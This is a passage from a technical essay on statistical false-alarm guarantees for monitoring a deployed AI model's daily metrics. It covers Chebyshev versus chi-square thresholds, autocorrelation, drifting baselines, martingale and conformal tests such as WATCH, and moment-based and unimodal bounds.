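Dependence more often has the opposite effect, because unusual days tend to cluster. If each disturbance lasts five days and 1% of all days are disturbed, a new disturbance begins about once every 500 days. The operator still gets 3.65 false alarms a year on average, but almost half of all years have none, compared with 2.6% if the days were independent.

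A long mean run length can also be misleading. Suppose the operator sets a rank threshold at the largest of 99 calibration distances. If the readings are exchangeable, the distances on the next n days all stay below it with probability 99/(99 + n). The mean run length is infinite because these probabilities sum to infinity, yet the chance of a false alarm in the first year is 79%.

Holmes, Kojadinovic and Verhoijsen (2022), in *Multi-purpose open-end monitoring procedures for multivariate observations*, note that a chart designed for a given mean run length is certain to declare a change eventually, even if none has occurred, which is a drawback when false alarms have serious consequences. They instead follow Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) in limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

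### Correlation between days

Consecutive readings are autocorrelated when a metric that is high today tends to be high tomorrow. Autocorrelation does not affect the bound for a single check if the operator knows the true mean and covariance, because the proof uses the average of D² on a normal day and does not use the previous day's reading.

The guarantee limits the average false-alarm rate over all days, but not the rate on the day after an alarm. With the five-day disturbances above, a false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another the next day.

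Autocorrelation does break the bound when the operator monitors an average of several readings and calculates its covariance as if the readings were independent. The standard example is a first-order autoregression, in which each day's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous day's deviation plus an independent error. Readings k days apart then have a correlation of φ^k. If a single reading has variance σ², the average of h consecutive readings has variance

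(σ²/h) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/h) φ^k],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to h − 1. Someone who assumes independence uses only σ²/h. For long averages the factor in square brackets approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 for φ = 0.5. For a weekly average it is 2.43.

Suppose all five of the assistant's metrics follow this model with φ = 0.5, and the operator checks their weekly averages using the daily covariance matrix divided by seven. D² then averages 12.2 in normal weeks instead of 5. By the formula for a wrong baseline, the threshold of 500 now guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 2.4% instead of 1%. But if the metrics are jointly normal, the chi-square threshold raises a false alarm in 29% of normal weeks.

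Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*, derive the covariance of a batch average when each metric also depends on the earlier values of the others. They simulated two metrics and monitored them with a chart designed for independent readings and a mean run length of 370 checks. The run length fell well below 370 as the dependence grew. Under their formula, with batches of seven and no dependence between different metrics over time, the mean run length is about 34 checks for a coefficient of 0.3 and about 5 for 0.7.

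They also fitted a model to 100 readings of viscosity and temperature from a chemical process. In this model, the variances of averages of five readings are 3.3 and 3.8 times what they would be if successive readings were independent. If an operator set the alarm threshold assuming independence, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 3.2 times the target.

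Using the correct covariance restores the run length of 370, but the chart then takes longer to detect a change. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues calculated the delay for three metrics and batches of seven, with each metric shifting by half the standard deviation of its daily error. The chart takes 7.7 checks on average to detect the shift when the readings are independent and 115 when the coefficient is 0.7.

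A common alternative is to predict each reading from the previous one and monitor the prediction errors, which are independent over time. This was even slower. For two metrics with strongly correlated errors, a coefficient of 0.7 and a shift of one standard deviation, monitoring the prediction errors took 121 batches on average to raise an alarm, compared with 65 for the original readings. This is probably because the prediction soon adapts to the failure. After a day, the next prediction already includes 70% of the shift.

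These results assume normal metrics, a known model and independent batches. An operator who doesn't want to rely on a model can estimate the covariance directly from past weekly averages. But with the finite-sample Chebyshev inequality, a 1% false-alarm target requires 499 weekly averages, which take almost ten years to collect.

The same mistake is possible within a single day. The usual formula for the variance of a rate, p(1 − p)/n for n conversations, assumes that the conversations are independent. If every pair of the day's 10,000 conversations has a correlation of 0.001, the variance of the daily rate is eleven times what the formula gives. The operator avoids this error by estimating the variance from the daily rates.

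### Baselines that move

A baseline that is correct at first may become wrong later. For example, customers of a travel company ask different questions in December than in March, and the normal rates of tool failures and complaints may change as a result.

If the baseline covers whole years, its covariance includes the seasonal variation, and the Chebyshev bound still limits the share of checks that raise a false alarm over the year, but those false alarms may all fall in December. The larger covariance also makes failures harder to detect in the other months.

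If the baseline covers only the quiet months, seasonal change acts like an error in the mean. Suppose it moves the mean by 10 units of distance. With the chi-square threshold, the monitor would raise an alarm almost every day in December. With the Chebyshev threshold, the false-alarm rate is at most 3.2% for any distribution with the assumed covariance, and close to zero for normal metrics. The high threshold helps here, but the monitor would also miss a real failure of the same size.

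The operator could keep a separate baseline for each season or weekday, but each baseline would then have fewer readings. At a 1% target, a baseline for Mondays alone needs 99 weeks for a rank threshold and 499 weeks for the finite-sample Chebyshev threshold.

Updates to the assistant are a harder problem. If the company releases a new version every month, each version provides only about 30 readings, too few for either threshold. The operator can pool readings from several versions, but pooling is safe only if the updates hardly affect the metrics. If each update changes the normal rates by a random amount, all the days of one version share that change. The 730 daily readings from two years then contain only 24 independent examples of what an update can do.

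Many monitors deal with changing conditions by re-estimating the baseline from a recent window, so a slow deterioration becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the complaint rate is uncorrelated with the other metrics and rises by 0.01 percentage points (a tenth of its standard deviation) a day. After a year, it has gone from 1% to almost 4.7%. With a fixed baseline, the rise would reach the chi-square threshold after about 39 days and the Chebyshev threshold after 224.

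With a baseline estimated from the previous 80 days, the rise may never be noticed. The window's mean lags the current day by 40.5 days, or 4.05 standard deviations, but the trend also increases the standard deviation of the readings in the window by a factor of 2.5. Apart from daily noise, the rise therefore adds only about 2.6 to D² in the long run, and about 3.5 at its peak. Both amounts are far below the Chebyshev threshold, and the rise increases the daily chance of a chi-square alarm by only a few percentage points.

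A steeper rise would hardly help. If the metric rises by r a day and the window has w days, the window's mean lags the current value by r(w + 1)/2, and the trend alone gives the window a variance of r²w(w + 1)/12. The squared lag divided by this variance is 3(w + 1)/w, so once a steady rise fills the window, it adds barely more than 3 to D², however steep the rise is.

The operator can reduce this problem by ending the window earlier. If the 80-day window ends 90 days before the current day, the same rise eventually adds 27 to D², which exceeds the chi-square threshold of 15.1 but not the Chebyshev threshold. However, this also makes the monitor slower to accept harmless changes.

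### From Markov's inequality to Ville's

Tests designed for continuous checking accumulate evidence from day to day, and statisticians usually describe them as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets every day that the system is not behaving normally. The bets must be fair, which means that on normal days the expected wealth after the next bet, given everything so far, equals the current wealth. If the wealth can never become negative, it is called a test martingale.

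Ville proved in 1939 that if the system always behaves normally, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches c, the average wealth on any given day is still 1, because stopping a fair game does not change its average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the gambler has stopped by that day is then at most 1/c. With an alarm set at a wealth of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The same limit holds for an e-process, a running quantity that is an e-value under any rule for when to stop.

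The Chebyshev statistic lends itself to such a bet, because D²/N averages 1 on normal days. The gambler can stake a fifth of the wealth on it each day, so that the wealth is multiplied by

0.8 + 0.2 × D²/N.

This test is distribution-free, like the single-check bound, but it detects far more than the yearly threshold of 36,500 does. If the metrics are normally distributed and a failure permanently shifts their mean by 4 units of distance, the wealth typically grows by a factor of 1.6 a day and reaches 20 in about a week.

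A long normal period makes the test slower to detect a failure. The wealth typically shrinks over normal days, and its average stays at 1 only because of rare large gains. After a normal year the wealth is likely to be around 0.07, and the same failure then takes about 12 days to detect.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this loss of sensitivity. A new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins every day, and the monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches c. On normal days the expected total grows by exactly 1 a day, so the mean run length before a false alarm is at least c days. Setting c = 100 guarantees the same mean run length as independent single checks with a 1% false-alarm rate. The procedure detects the failure of 4 units in about eight days or less, however long the system was normal before. In exchange, it does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

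Both tests need a stronger assumption than the single-check bound. The expected value of D², given all earlier days, must be at most N, and autocorrelation can violate this. Suppose a supplier outage counts as normal operation and gives D² = 45. One such day multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.6, and four in a row multiply it by 46, which is enough for a false alarm. If outages usually last several days, the 5% guarantee fails, though the 1% bound for a single check still holds.

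### Monitoring sums and averages

In 1965, Dubins and Savage published a version of Chebyshev's inequality that holds at all times simultaneously. Let M be a running sum whose steps each have mean zero given the past, and let V be the running sum of the steps' variances, also given the past. For any positive numbers a and b, the probability that M ever reaches a + bV is at most 1/(1 + ab).

At one fixed time, the probability that M reaches d√V is at most 1/(1 + d²) by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The inequality for all times gives the same bound when ab = d², but with a higher threshold. This threshold is 2d√V when V = a/b, which is twice the fixed-time threshold, and it is more than twice the fixed-time threshold at earlier and later times.

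An operator who knows which weighted sum of the metrics would be harmful can add up its standardised daily values and raise an alarm when the total reaches a + bn on day n. For at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, ab has to be 19, and a = 23.9 with b = 0.8 makes the limit as low as possible on day 30. If a failure permanently raises the weighted sum by two standard deviations from the first day, the total reaches the limit after about 20 days. Separate daily checks would need a threshold of 85 standard deviations to give a 5% guarantee for just one year.

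*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2022) uses this inequality to construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a given probability, all contain the true mean. Ordinary Chebyshev intervals do not have this property at any confidence level, because an interval recalculated after every reading will almost surely miss the mean at some point.

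The width of the Dubins–Savage intervals grows like 1/√α as the allowed error probability α shrinks, just as the Chebyshev threshold for D does. The best method of Wang and Ramdas reduces the influence of outlying readings before combining them, and its width grows only like √log(1/α). It still assumes only an upper limit on the variance. No method can achieve this slower growth with a single reading, because the worst-case distribution attains Chebyshev's bound. With many readings, an operator can therefore use very small error probabilities without assuming light tails.

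For several metrics together, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors*, give a limit in Mahalanobis distance. It requires a known, constant covariance matrix and sub-Gaussian readings, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that covariance. With probability 1 − α, the average of the first n readings always stays within

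1.21 √(N/n) + 1.682 √((log(1.65/α) + 2 log(log₂ n + 1))/n)

of the true mean. For five metrics and α = 5%, this is 5.9 units on the first day, 1.3 on day 30 and 0.39 on day 365. A lasting shift of one unit, which a single check would almost always miss, takes about seven weeks to detect if it begins on the first day.

Chugg and colleagues also give a version for heavy-tailed readings, which assumes only an upper limit on their average squared length. The whitened deviations of the assistant's metrics have an average squared length of exactly N, so the operator can apply this version knowing only the mean and covariance. With constant weights tuned for day 365, the average must be 2.6 units from the baseline mean on that day to trigger an alarm, compared with 0.39 for sub-Gaussian readings.

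All these methods fail if past readings help predict the next deviation. The procedure of Holmes and colleagues allows for such dependence. For each of a set of chosen points, it records each day whether every metric is at or below its value at that point. It then looks for the time when the frequencies of these events before and after differ most. It scales this difference using a covariance that includes the covariances between different days, as the correct covariance of a batch average does. The procedure can detect any change that affects these frequencies, not only a change in the means. But its limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm holds only approximately, for a long enough baseline, and the simulations cover at most three metrics.

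### WATCH

An operator who doesn't know the mean and covariance can use conformal p-values, which are based on how each reading ranks among those so far. If the readings are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A gambler can start with a wealth of 1 and bet that the p-values will be smaller than this distribution predicts. The gambler's wealth over time is called a conformal test martingale. If the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches c, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c by Ville's inequality.

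This test raises an alarm after any detectable change, including harmless ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed a version that adapts to some of them. It monitors a model that predicts a label from an input, such as a patient's risk of sepsis from health records, and works as follows:

1. Score each new case by how far the model's prediction is from the true label, and convert the score into a conformal p-value.
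2. Multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. A fixed rule spreads the wealth over the three choices using past p-values only.
3. Run a second test martingale on the inputs alone.
4. If the second test detects a change in the inputs, train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. Use it to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new inputs.
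5. Raise an alarm if the wealth from the weighted p-values reaches c.

If more young patients arrive and the model predicts their risk well, the weights adjust and there is no alarm. If both tests react, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to compensate. If only the main test reacts, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that this relation is constant and that the estimated weights are correct. The theory also requires that each new case be independent of the order of the earlier ones, given their values. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later revision, after finding a three-observation counterexample to their original theorem. It holds automatically in the setting of their experiments.

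In one experiment with data from a US survey of medical expenditure, the population changed after 500 of 3,000 test cases in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable. The standard martingale test raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. With images of increasing brightness distortion, the standard test reacted to the mildest level, while the weighted test raised an alarm only at the most severe.

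The comparison for harmful changes was with an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the model's error rate directly. The table gives the number of cases between the change and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 603 |
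| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH's advantage was smaller when both methods guaranteed only a mean run length of 20,000 cases. With the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, while the better version of the earlier method needed 111, 154 and 193.

These delays would be short if the operator scored every conversation, but a monitor with one reading a day would take four to six months. WATCH's bets also limit its speed, because each check can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5. An alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore takes at least 12 checks, even if every answer is harmful from the first day. An operator still needs a threshold for single readings to catch sudden breakdowns. The experiments used small predictive models with known labels, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models and AI agents to future work.

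### Testing for harm instead of change

Another way to deal with harmless changes is to test only whether performance has worsened by more than a set tolerance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor the average loss since deployment, where each answer's loss lies between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower limit on this average, valid at all times, exceeds an upper limit on the loss before deployment by more than the tolerance. As long as the average loss stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if conditions keep changing.

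People have to label some of the answers as right or wrong, which is expensive, so the method has a second model label many more and uses the human labels to correct that model's average error. Poor labels from the second model slow detection but do not affect the guarantee.

In a test with the small language model Qwen2-VL-2B, each step had one human label and 15 machine labels. From step 200, the model received questions it could not answer correctly. The average loss exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at step 450. In separate runs without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

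Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. GLIDE, which implements this method, warns that the delay grows with the length of the stable period before the failure. Suppose the assistant's complaint rate jumps from 1% to 3% after a normal year, and the tolerance is half a percentage point. The average since deployment takes 122 days to exceed 1.5%, and the alarm comes later still. An average over the last 30 days would exceed 1.5% after eight days.

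The method monitors one loss, but the operator has five metrics. Five separate monitors, each with a fifth of the allowed false-alarm probability, would miss unusual combinations such as many tool failures with few complaints. The operator can keep the joint test by defining the loss as 1 on days when D² exceeds the chi-square threshold of 15.1 and 0 otherwise. This loss requires no labeling, and the monitor raises an alarm only when such days have become clearly more frequent than in the baseline.

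## Simulations of the two thresholds, and what further knowledge of the distribution gains

The chi-square threshold is exact for normal metrics and far too low for the worst-case distribution. Real metrics usually lie in between. Simulations and exact calculations show how the two thresholds perform on such data, and how much the operator can lower the Chebyshev threshold by knowing more than the mean and covariance.

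### A simulation with heavy-tailed noise

Renganathan and colleagues tested both thresholds in a 2019 paper on industrial control systems, using a simulation of a small plant with two sensors (N = 2). For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the chi-square threshold is 5.99 and the Chebyshev threshold is 40. They ran 100,000 trials with normal noise and another 100,000 with noise from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. The table gives the resulting false-alarm rates.

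| Noise | Chi-square threshold | Chebyshev threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 0% |
| Student's t | 29.81% | 0.83% |

The 29.81% looks like strong evidence against the chi-square threshold, but it does not fit the set-up. According to the paper, both kinds of noise have the same covariance. For two metrics that follow a joint t distribution with five degrees of freedom and have the covariance the monitor assumes,

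P(D² ≥ x) = (1 + x/3)^(−5/2).

This gives a false-alarm rate of 6.4% at the threshold of 5.99 and 0.13% at 40. The monitor compares the readings with a plant model's predictions, so the model's errors add to the sensor noise. These errors account for at most about a tenth of the variance, and adding them should bring the distribution closer to normal.

The figures are also inconsistent whatever the shape of the noise. If D² is at least 5.99 in 29.81% of trials and at least 40 in 0.83%, its average is at least 0.2898 × 5.99 + 0.0083 × 40 = 2.07, but with the stated covariance the average is exactly 2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the average over 100,000 trials would have a standard error of only about 0.014. The real average was also probably much higher than 2.07, because an average that low would require D² to be zero in the other 70% of trials. Either the noise varied more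 than the paper states, or the monitor used too small a covariance matrix.

One way to make such a mistake is to forget that a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a variance of ν/(ν − 2), which is 5/3 for ν = 5. Multiplying the noise by √((ν − 2)/ν) gives a variance of 1, and *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) does this when it compares several distributions for a power grid. But omitting this step would give false-alarm rates of only 14% and 0.41%. A rate of 29.81% would require a covariance about 3.2 times the value assumed in the monitor if the noise follows a t distribution, and about 2.5 times if it is normal.

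The simulation is therefore better evidence about a wrong baseline than about heavy tails. If the true covariance is three times the assumed one, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 15%, but the simulated rate with the Chebyshev threshold was 0.83%. A high threshold can keep false alarms rare despite a large error in the covariance, but it can also let more tampering go undetected.

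### Other distributions with the right covariance

The next table gives the false-alarm rate of the chi-square threshold for two metrics whose mean and covariance the operator knows exactly. In the contaminated normal distribution, the standard deviations are three times as large on 5% of days as on the others. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. The exponential distribution is strongly skewed, and the two exponential metrics are independent.

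| Distribution | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 1% |
| Contaminated normal | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Laplace | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Exponential | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Worst case | 33% | 22% |

For a 5% target, the chi-square threshold is tolerable with all of these distributions except the worst case. For a 1% target, it produces three to four times as many false alarms as intended. The Chebyshev threshold for a 5% target gives false-alarm rates between 0.05% and about 0.2% for the four non-normal shapes.

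The chi-square threshold does worse with more metrics and smaller targets. If the assistant's five metrics follow a joint t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the false-alarm rate is 5.0% for a 1% target and 1.7% for a 0.01% target, which is 170 times the intended rate. In a joint t distribution, all the metrics tend to be extreme on the same days, so adding metrics does not reduce the effect of the heavy tails. A threshold of 32.9, about twice the chi-square threshold of 15.1, would give exactly 1%. With the Chebyshev threshold of 500, a false alarm would occur about once in 180 years.

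Simulations of related control charts found smaller effects. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) tested a chart that plots a weighted average of recent readings, with limits designed for normal data. The mean run length before a false alarm was 0.5% longer with skewed (lognormal) data and 0.2% shorter with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested a chart that adds up deviations over time. Symmetric heavy tails hardly affected it, but contamination reduced the mean run length from a design value of 30 checks to about 28 when 5% of the data came from a wider distribution, and to between 26 and 27 when 10% did.

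These charts monitor the ratio of two quantities instead of D², and each plotted point uses the average of five readings, which brings the data closer to normal. The percentages also understate the effect, because both charts are for short production runs, which cap the run length. For example, if a run of 30 checks without an alarm counts as 31, a fall in the mean run length from 30 to 28 means roughly three times as many false alarms.

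### Thresholds from simulated rocket launches

*Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (Engelstad, Darr and colleagues, 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to data from a detailed simulation of the system that pressurises a rocket's propellant tank. Valves open and close at irregular times, so the pressure and temperature curves have kinks and the readings are far from normally distributed.

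For each of seven sensors, the detector treats a window of successive readings as one joint reading and measures its distance from the mean, using a mean and covariance estimated from simulated fault-free trials. It then uses the largest of the seven distances. The distance that 99% of fault-free trials stay below was often 30% or 40% higher than it would be for normally distributed data. Engelstad and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the fault-free trials themselves, much as a rank threshold is set.

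For a window of 20 readings, the chi-square threshold at a 1% target is a distance of 6.1. Raising it by 30% to 40% gives 8.0 to 8.6, while the Chebyshev threshold is 44.7. For this system, the chi-square threshold would have been clearly too low and the Chebyshev threshold about five times too high. Some of that 30% to 40% increase may come from taking the largest of seven distances, which alone would raise the threshold for normal data by about 8%.

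With these thresholds, the detector could identify all 24 types of simulated fault. But Engelstad and colleagues had already used it to find faults too weak to detect and had adjusted the simulation accordingly, so this result is little evidence of how well it would detect faults in a real launch.

### If the operator knows the variance of D²

In their 2019 paper, Renganathan and colleagues suggested lowering the Chebyshev threshold by using more information about the distribution, such as its higher moments. The k-th moment of a quantity is the average of its k-th power. The Chebyshev threshold uses only the first moment of D², which is N. Suppose the operator also knows the variance of D², written v. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which we used earlier for a weighted sum of the metrics, also applies to D² itself:

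P(D² ≥ N + s√v) ≤ 1/(1 + s²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives s = √((1 − α)/α), so the threshold is

t² = N + √(v(1 − α)/α).

If the metrics are jointly normal, v = 2N. For the assistant's five metrics and a 1% target, the threshold is then 5 + √(10 × 99) = 36.5 instead of 500. The guarantee holds for every distribution, normal or not, for which D² has a mean of 5 and a variance of 10.

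The lower threshold makes the monitor far more useful. If a failure shifts normally distributed metrics by 10 units, the monitor almost never raises an alarm at a threshold of 500, but almost always does at 36.5. The shift needed for an even chance of detection is 5.7 units at 36.5, compared with 3.3 at the chi-square threshold and 22.3 at the Chebyshev threshold of 500.

The gain depends on v and disappears when v is large enough. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) gives the sharp bound for a non-negative quantity with a known mean and variance. For values below N + v/N, this bound is the same as Markov's inequality, so knowing the variance doesn't improve it. With five metrics and a 1% target, knowing v lowers the threshold only if v is below 2,475. The worst-case distribution for the Chebyshev threshold, in which D² is 500 on 1% of days and zero on the rest,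 has exactly this variance.

For indicators of rare incidents, using v may or may not lower the threshold. With five independent incidents that each have a daily probability of 0.02, v is 235 and the threshold falls to 158. Four incidents on the same day are then enough to trigger an alarm, whereas even all five could not reach the Chebyshev threshold of 500. If each incident has a probability of 1/501, v is 2,490 and the operator gains nothing.

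### Three and four moments

*Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to any number of moments. The method uses the moments of D² rather than those of the metrics, because finding the best bound from four or more moments of several metrics is NP-hard. For four moments, it replaces the quadratic functions that gave the earlier bounds with polynomials of degree four in D². It uses semidefinite programming to find the polynomial that gives the lowest bound, then adjusts the threshold until this bound equals the target rate.

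They tested it with two sensors and a target of 5%. The table gives each threshold for D², followed by the resulting false-alarm rate.

| Known moments of D² | Normal noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 (0%) | 39.83 (0%) |
| Two | 10.77 (0.45%) | 17.23 (0.9%) |
| Four | 9.13 (1%) | 16.54 (1%) |

The chi-square threshold of 5.99 gave the intended 5% false-alarm rate with normal noise. All these false-alarm rates agree with exact calculations, so the sequel doesn't have the problem of the 2019 simulation. The lower thresholds also limit how much tampering can go undetected.

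Most of the gain comes from knowing the variance of D². For normal noise, this lowers the threshold from 40 to 10.77, and adding the next two moments lowers it only to 9.13. Those two moments make even less difference for Laplace noise, but higher moments matter more when the target rate is smaller. The next table applies the method to the assistant's five metrics at a 1% target, using the moments that D² has for normal metrics. The last column gives the chance that a check detects a shift of 4 units if the metrics are in fact normal.

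| Known about D² | Threshold for D² | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 500 | almost never |
| Two moments | 36.5 | 5% |
| Three moments | 23.8 | 34% |
| Four moments | 19.7 | 52% |
| Whole distribution | 15.1 | 74% |

With four moments, the operator gets a threshold fairly close to the chi-square one and a guarantee for every distribution with those moments. Closed formulas exist for up to three moments, but the four-moment case is harder. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (2026) lists Bhattacharyya's 1987 closed-form bound for four moments, which Maher showed in 2019 is not the best possible.

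### Why higher moments are hard to estimate

An operator who doesn't know the moments has to estimate them from past readings, and estimates of high moments depend heavily on the largest readings. Suppose the assistant's metrics are normal and the operator has 1,000 past readings. Even if the operator uses the correct mean and covariance, the standard error is 2% for the estimated average of D², 7% for the estimated variance of D², and 13% for the estimated fourth moment of D².

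With heavy tails the estimates are much worse. If the five metrics follow a joint t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the variance of D² is 80, so the correct two-moment threshold is 94. But the standard error of the estimated variance is infinite, and a single extreme day can dominate the estimate however long the record is. The third and fourth moments of D² are infinite, so the four-moment method doesn't apply, even though any finite record will give finite estimates of those moments.

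Rare but routine events cause the same problem with more ordinary distributions. In the earlier example, a supplier had an outage on 2% of days, and each outage added about 45 to D². Suppose the operator knows the true mean and covariance of the metrics, and the other four metrics are normally distributed and uncorrelated with tool failures. The variance of D² is then about 47 and the two-moment threshold is about 73, so an outage by itself doesn't trigger an alarm. If the operator estimates this variance from 100 days without an outage, the threshold is about 33. The monitor raises an alarm on practically every outage day, and the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 1%. The Chebyshev threshold of 500 is safe in this case because it doesn't use the estimated variance.

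Renganathan and colleagues acknowledge that estimating higher moments takes more data, and they leave how much to future work. They suggest that the operator could assume only that each moment lies within a range, which would make the threshold higher but safer. The operator would still have to justify the range, and could instead use the same past readings to set a rank threshold, which doesn't require estimating moments.

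An approximate value for the variance of D² may still work in practice. If the metrics follow the joint t distribution but the operator wrongly uses v = 10, the value for jointly normal metrics, the threshold is 36.5 and the actual false-alarm rate is 0.8%. The inequality no longer guarantees the 1% target, but it is conservative enough to keep the rate below 1% in this case.

Higher moments are most useful when they follow from the design of the system. In the earlier example, a hash function divided 10,000 conversations a day among five copies of the assistant, and the assignments of any two conversations were independent. Some hash functions make the assignments of any four conversations independent. The variance of D² depends on at most four conversations at a time, so with such a function it is almost exactly 8, the same as if all the assignments were independent. The threshold for a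 1% target then falls from 400 to 4 + √(8 × 99) = 32.1.

### If the distribution has a single peak

The worst-case distribution puts nearly all days at the mean and the rest at a few distant points. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, argues that physical, technical and economic systems are unlikely to behave like this, and that one can often expect their distributions to be unimodal. A metric is unimodal if its density never rises as one moves away from a single peak, called the mode.

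Gauss proved in 1823 that if a metric is unimodal and its mean is also its mode, the probability that it deviates from the mean by at least k standard deviations is at most 4/(9k²), for k of at least 2/√3 (about 1.15). This bound is less than half of Chebyshev's 1/k². Gauss's inequality is three decades older than the Bienaymé–Chebyshev inequality (Klaassen, 2023, *A Markovian Gauß Inequality for Asymmetric Deviations from the Mode*).

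Goulart (2014), in *Generalized Gauss Inequalities in Optimization and Control*, illustrates the gain from knowing more about the distribution with the heights of Swiss people, which have a mean of 171.5 cm and a standard deviation of 7.5 cm. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most 14.1% of them are taller than 190 cm. If heights are unimodal, at most 6.3% are. A normal distribution would give 0.7%.

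For several metrics, the usual counterpart is star-unimodality, which means that the density never rises along any straight line leading away from the mode. The gain for the joint test then depends on N. To derive it, suppose the mode is at the mean. By a result the survey describes, we can generate any star-unimodal reading in two steps:

1. Draw an endpoint from some distribution, and let R be its Mahalanobis distance from the mean.
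2. Draw a number U evenly between 0 and 1, and place the reading at the fraction U^(1/N) of the way from the mean to the endpoint.

The distance of the reading is therefore D = U^(1/N) × R. The average of U^(2/N) is N/(N + 2). Since D² averages N and U is independent of R, R² must average N + 2. A reading can be at a distance of t or more only if R is at least t, and for a given R the chance is then

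1 − (t/R)^N.

We can bound this chance by a multiple of R², as in the proof of Markov's inequality. The chance divided by R² is largest when (R/t)^N = (N + 2)/2, where it equals (N/(N + 2)) × (2/(N + 2))^(2/N) / t². Multiplying by N + 2, the average of R², gives

P(D ≥ t) ≤ (2/(N + 2))^(2/N) × N/t².

For N = 1 the factor in front of N/t² is 4/9, so the bound is Gauss's inequality. Klaassen proves that case in a similar way. The table lists the factor and the resulting thresholds for D² at a 1% target.

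| Metrics (N) | Factor | Chebyshev | Unimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 100 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 500 | 303 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1,000 | 699 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 2,000 | 1,574 |

For the assistant, the threshold falls from 22.4 to 17.4 in units of distance. If nothing else changes and the other metrics are uncorrelated with the tool-failure rate, that rate must rise from 3% to about 11.6%, instead of 14.1%, for an even chance of an alarm. Knowing the variance of D² would help far more than knowing that the distribution has a single peak.

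The gain shrinks as N grows because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface. If readings are spread evenly over a ball, half of them lie in the outer 13% of the radius for five metrics and in the outer 3.4% for twenty. A star-unimodal distribution can therefore place its rare readings at nearly the same distance from the center.

The bound is sharp. In the worst case for five metrics, the reading is at the mean on 98.6% of days. On the other 1.4%, it lies between the mean and an endpoint 22.4 away, which is the old Chebyshev threshold. Five sevenths of these readings are more than 17.4 from the mean, so the reading is that far out on 1% of all days.

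### Whether the assistant's metrics are unimodal

The distributions of the assistant's metrics may well have more than one peak. A tool-failure rate has two if it is near 3% on most days and near 10% during a supplier's outage, and so does an indicator that is 1 on days with a particular incident and 0 otherwise. The false-alarm rate of the chi-square threshold is also furthest from its target in these cases, so assuming unimodality excludes many of the distributions that gave the operator a reason to use Chebyshev's inequality. The operator can't easily check the assumption from past readings, because a small second peak may correspond to only one or two days in a year.

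The derivation also assumes that the mode is at the mean, but for a skewed metric such as the harmful-output rate, the mode usually lies below the mean. Star-unimodality is highly sensitive to the choice of mode, according to *Orthounimodal Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021). This matters less for a single metric, because Vysochanskij and Petunin showed that the bound of 4/(9k²) holds for deviations from the mean wherever the mode is, as long as k is at least about 1.63. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) extends such bounds to limits at unequal distances above and below the mean.

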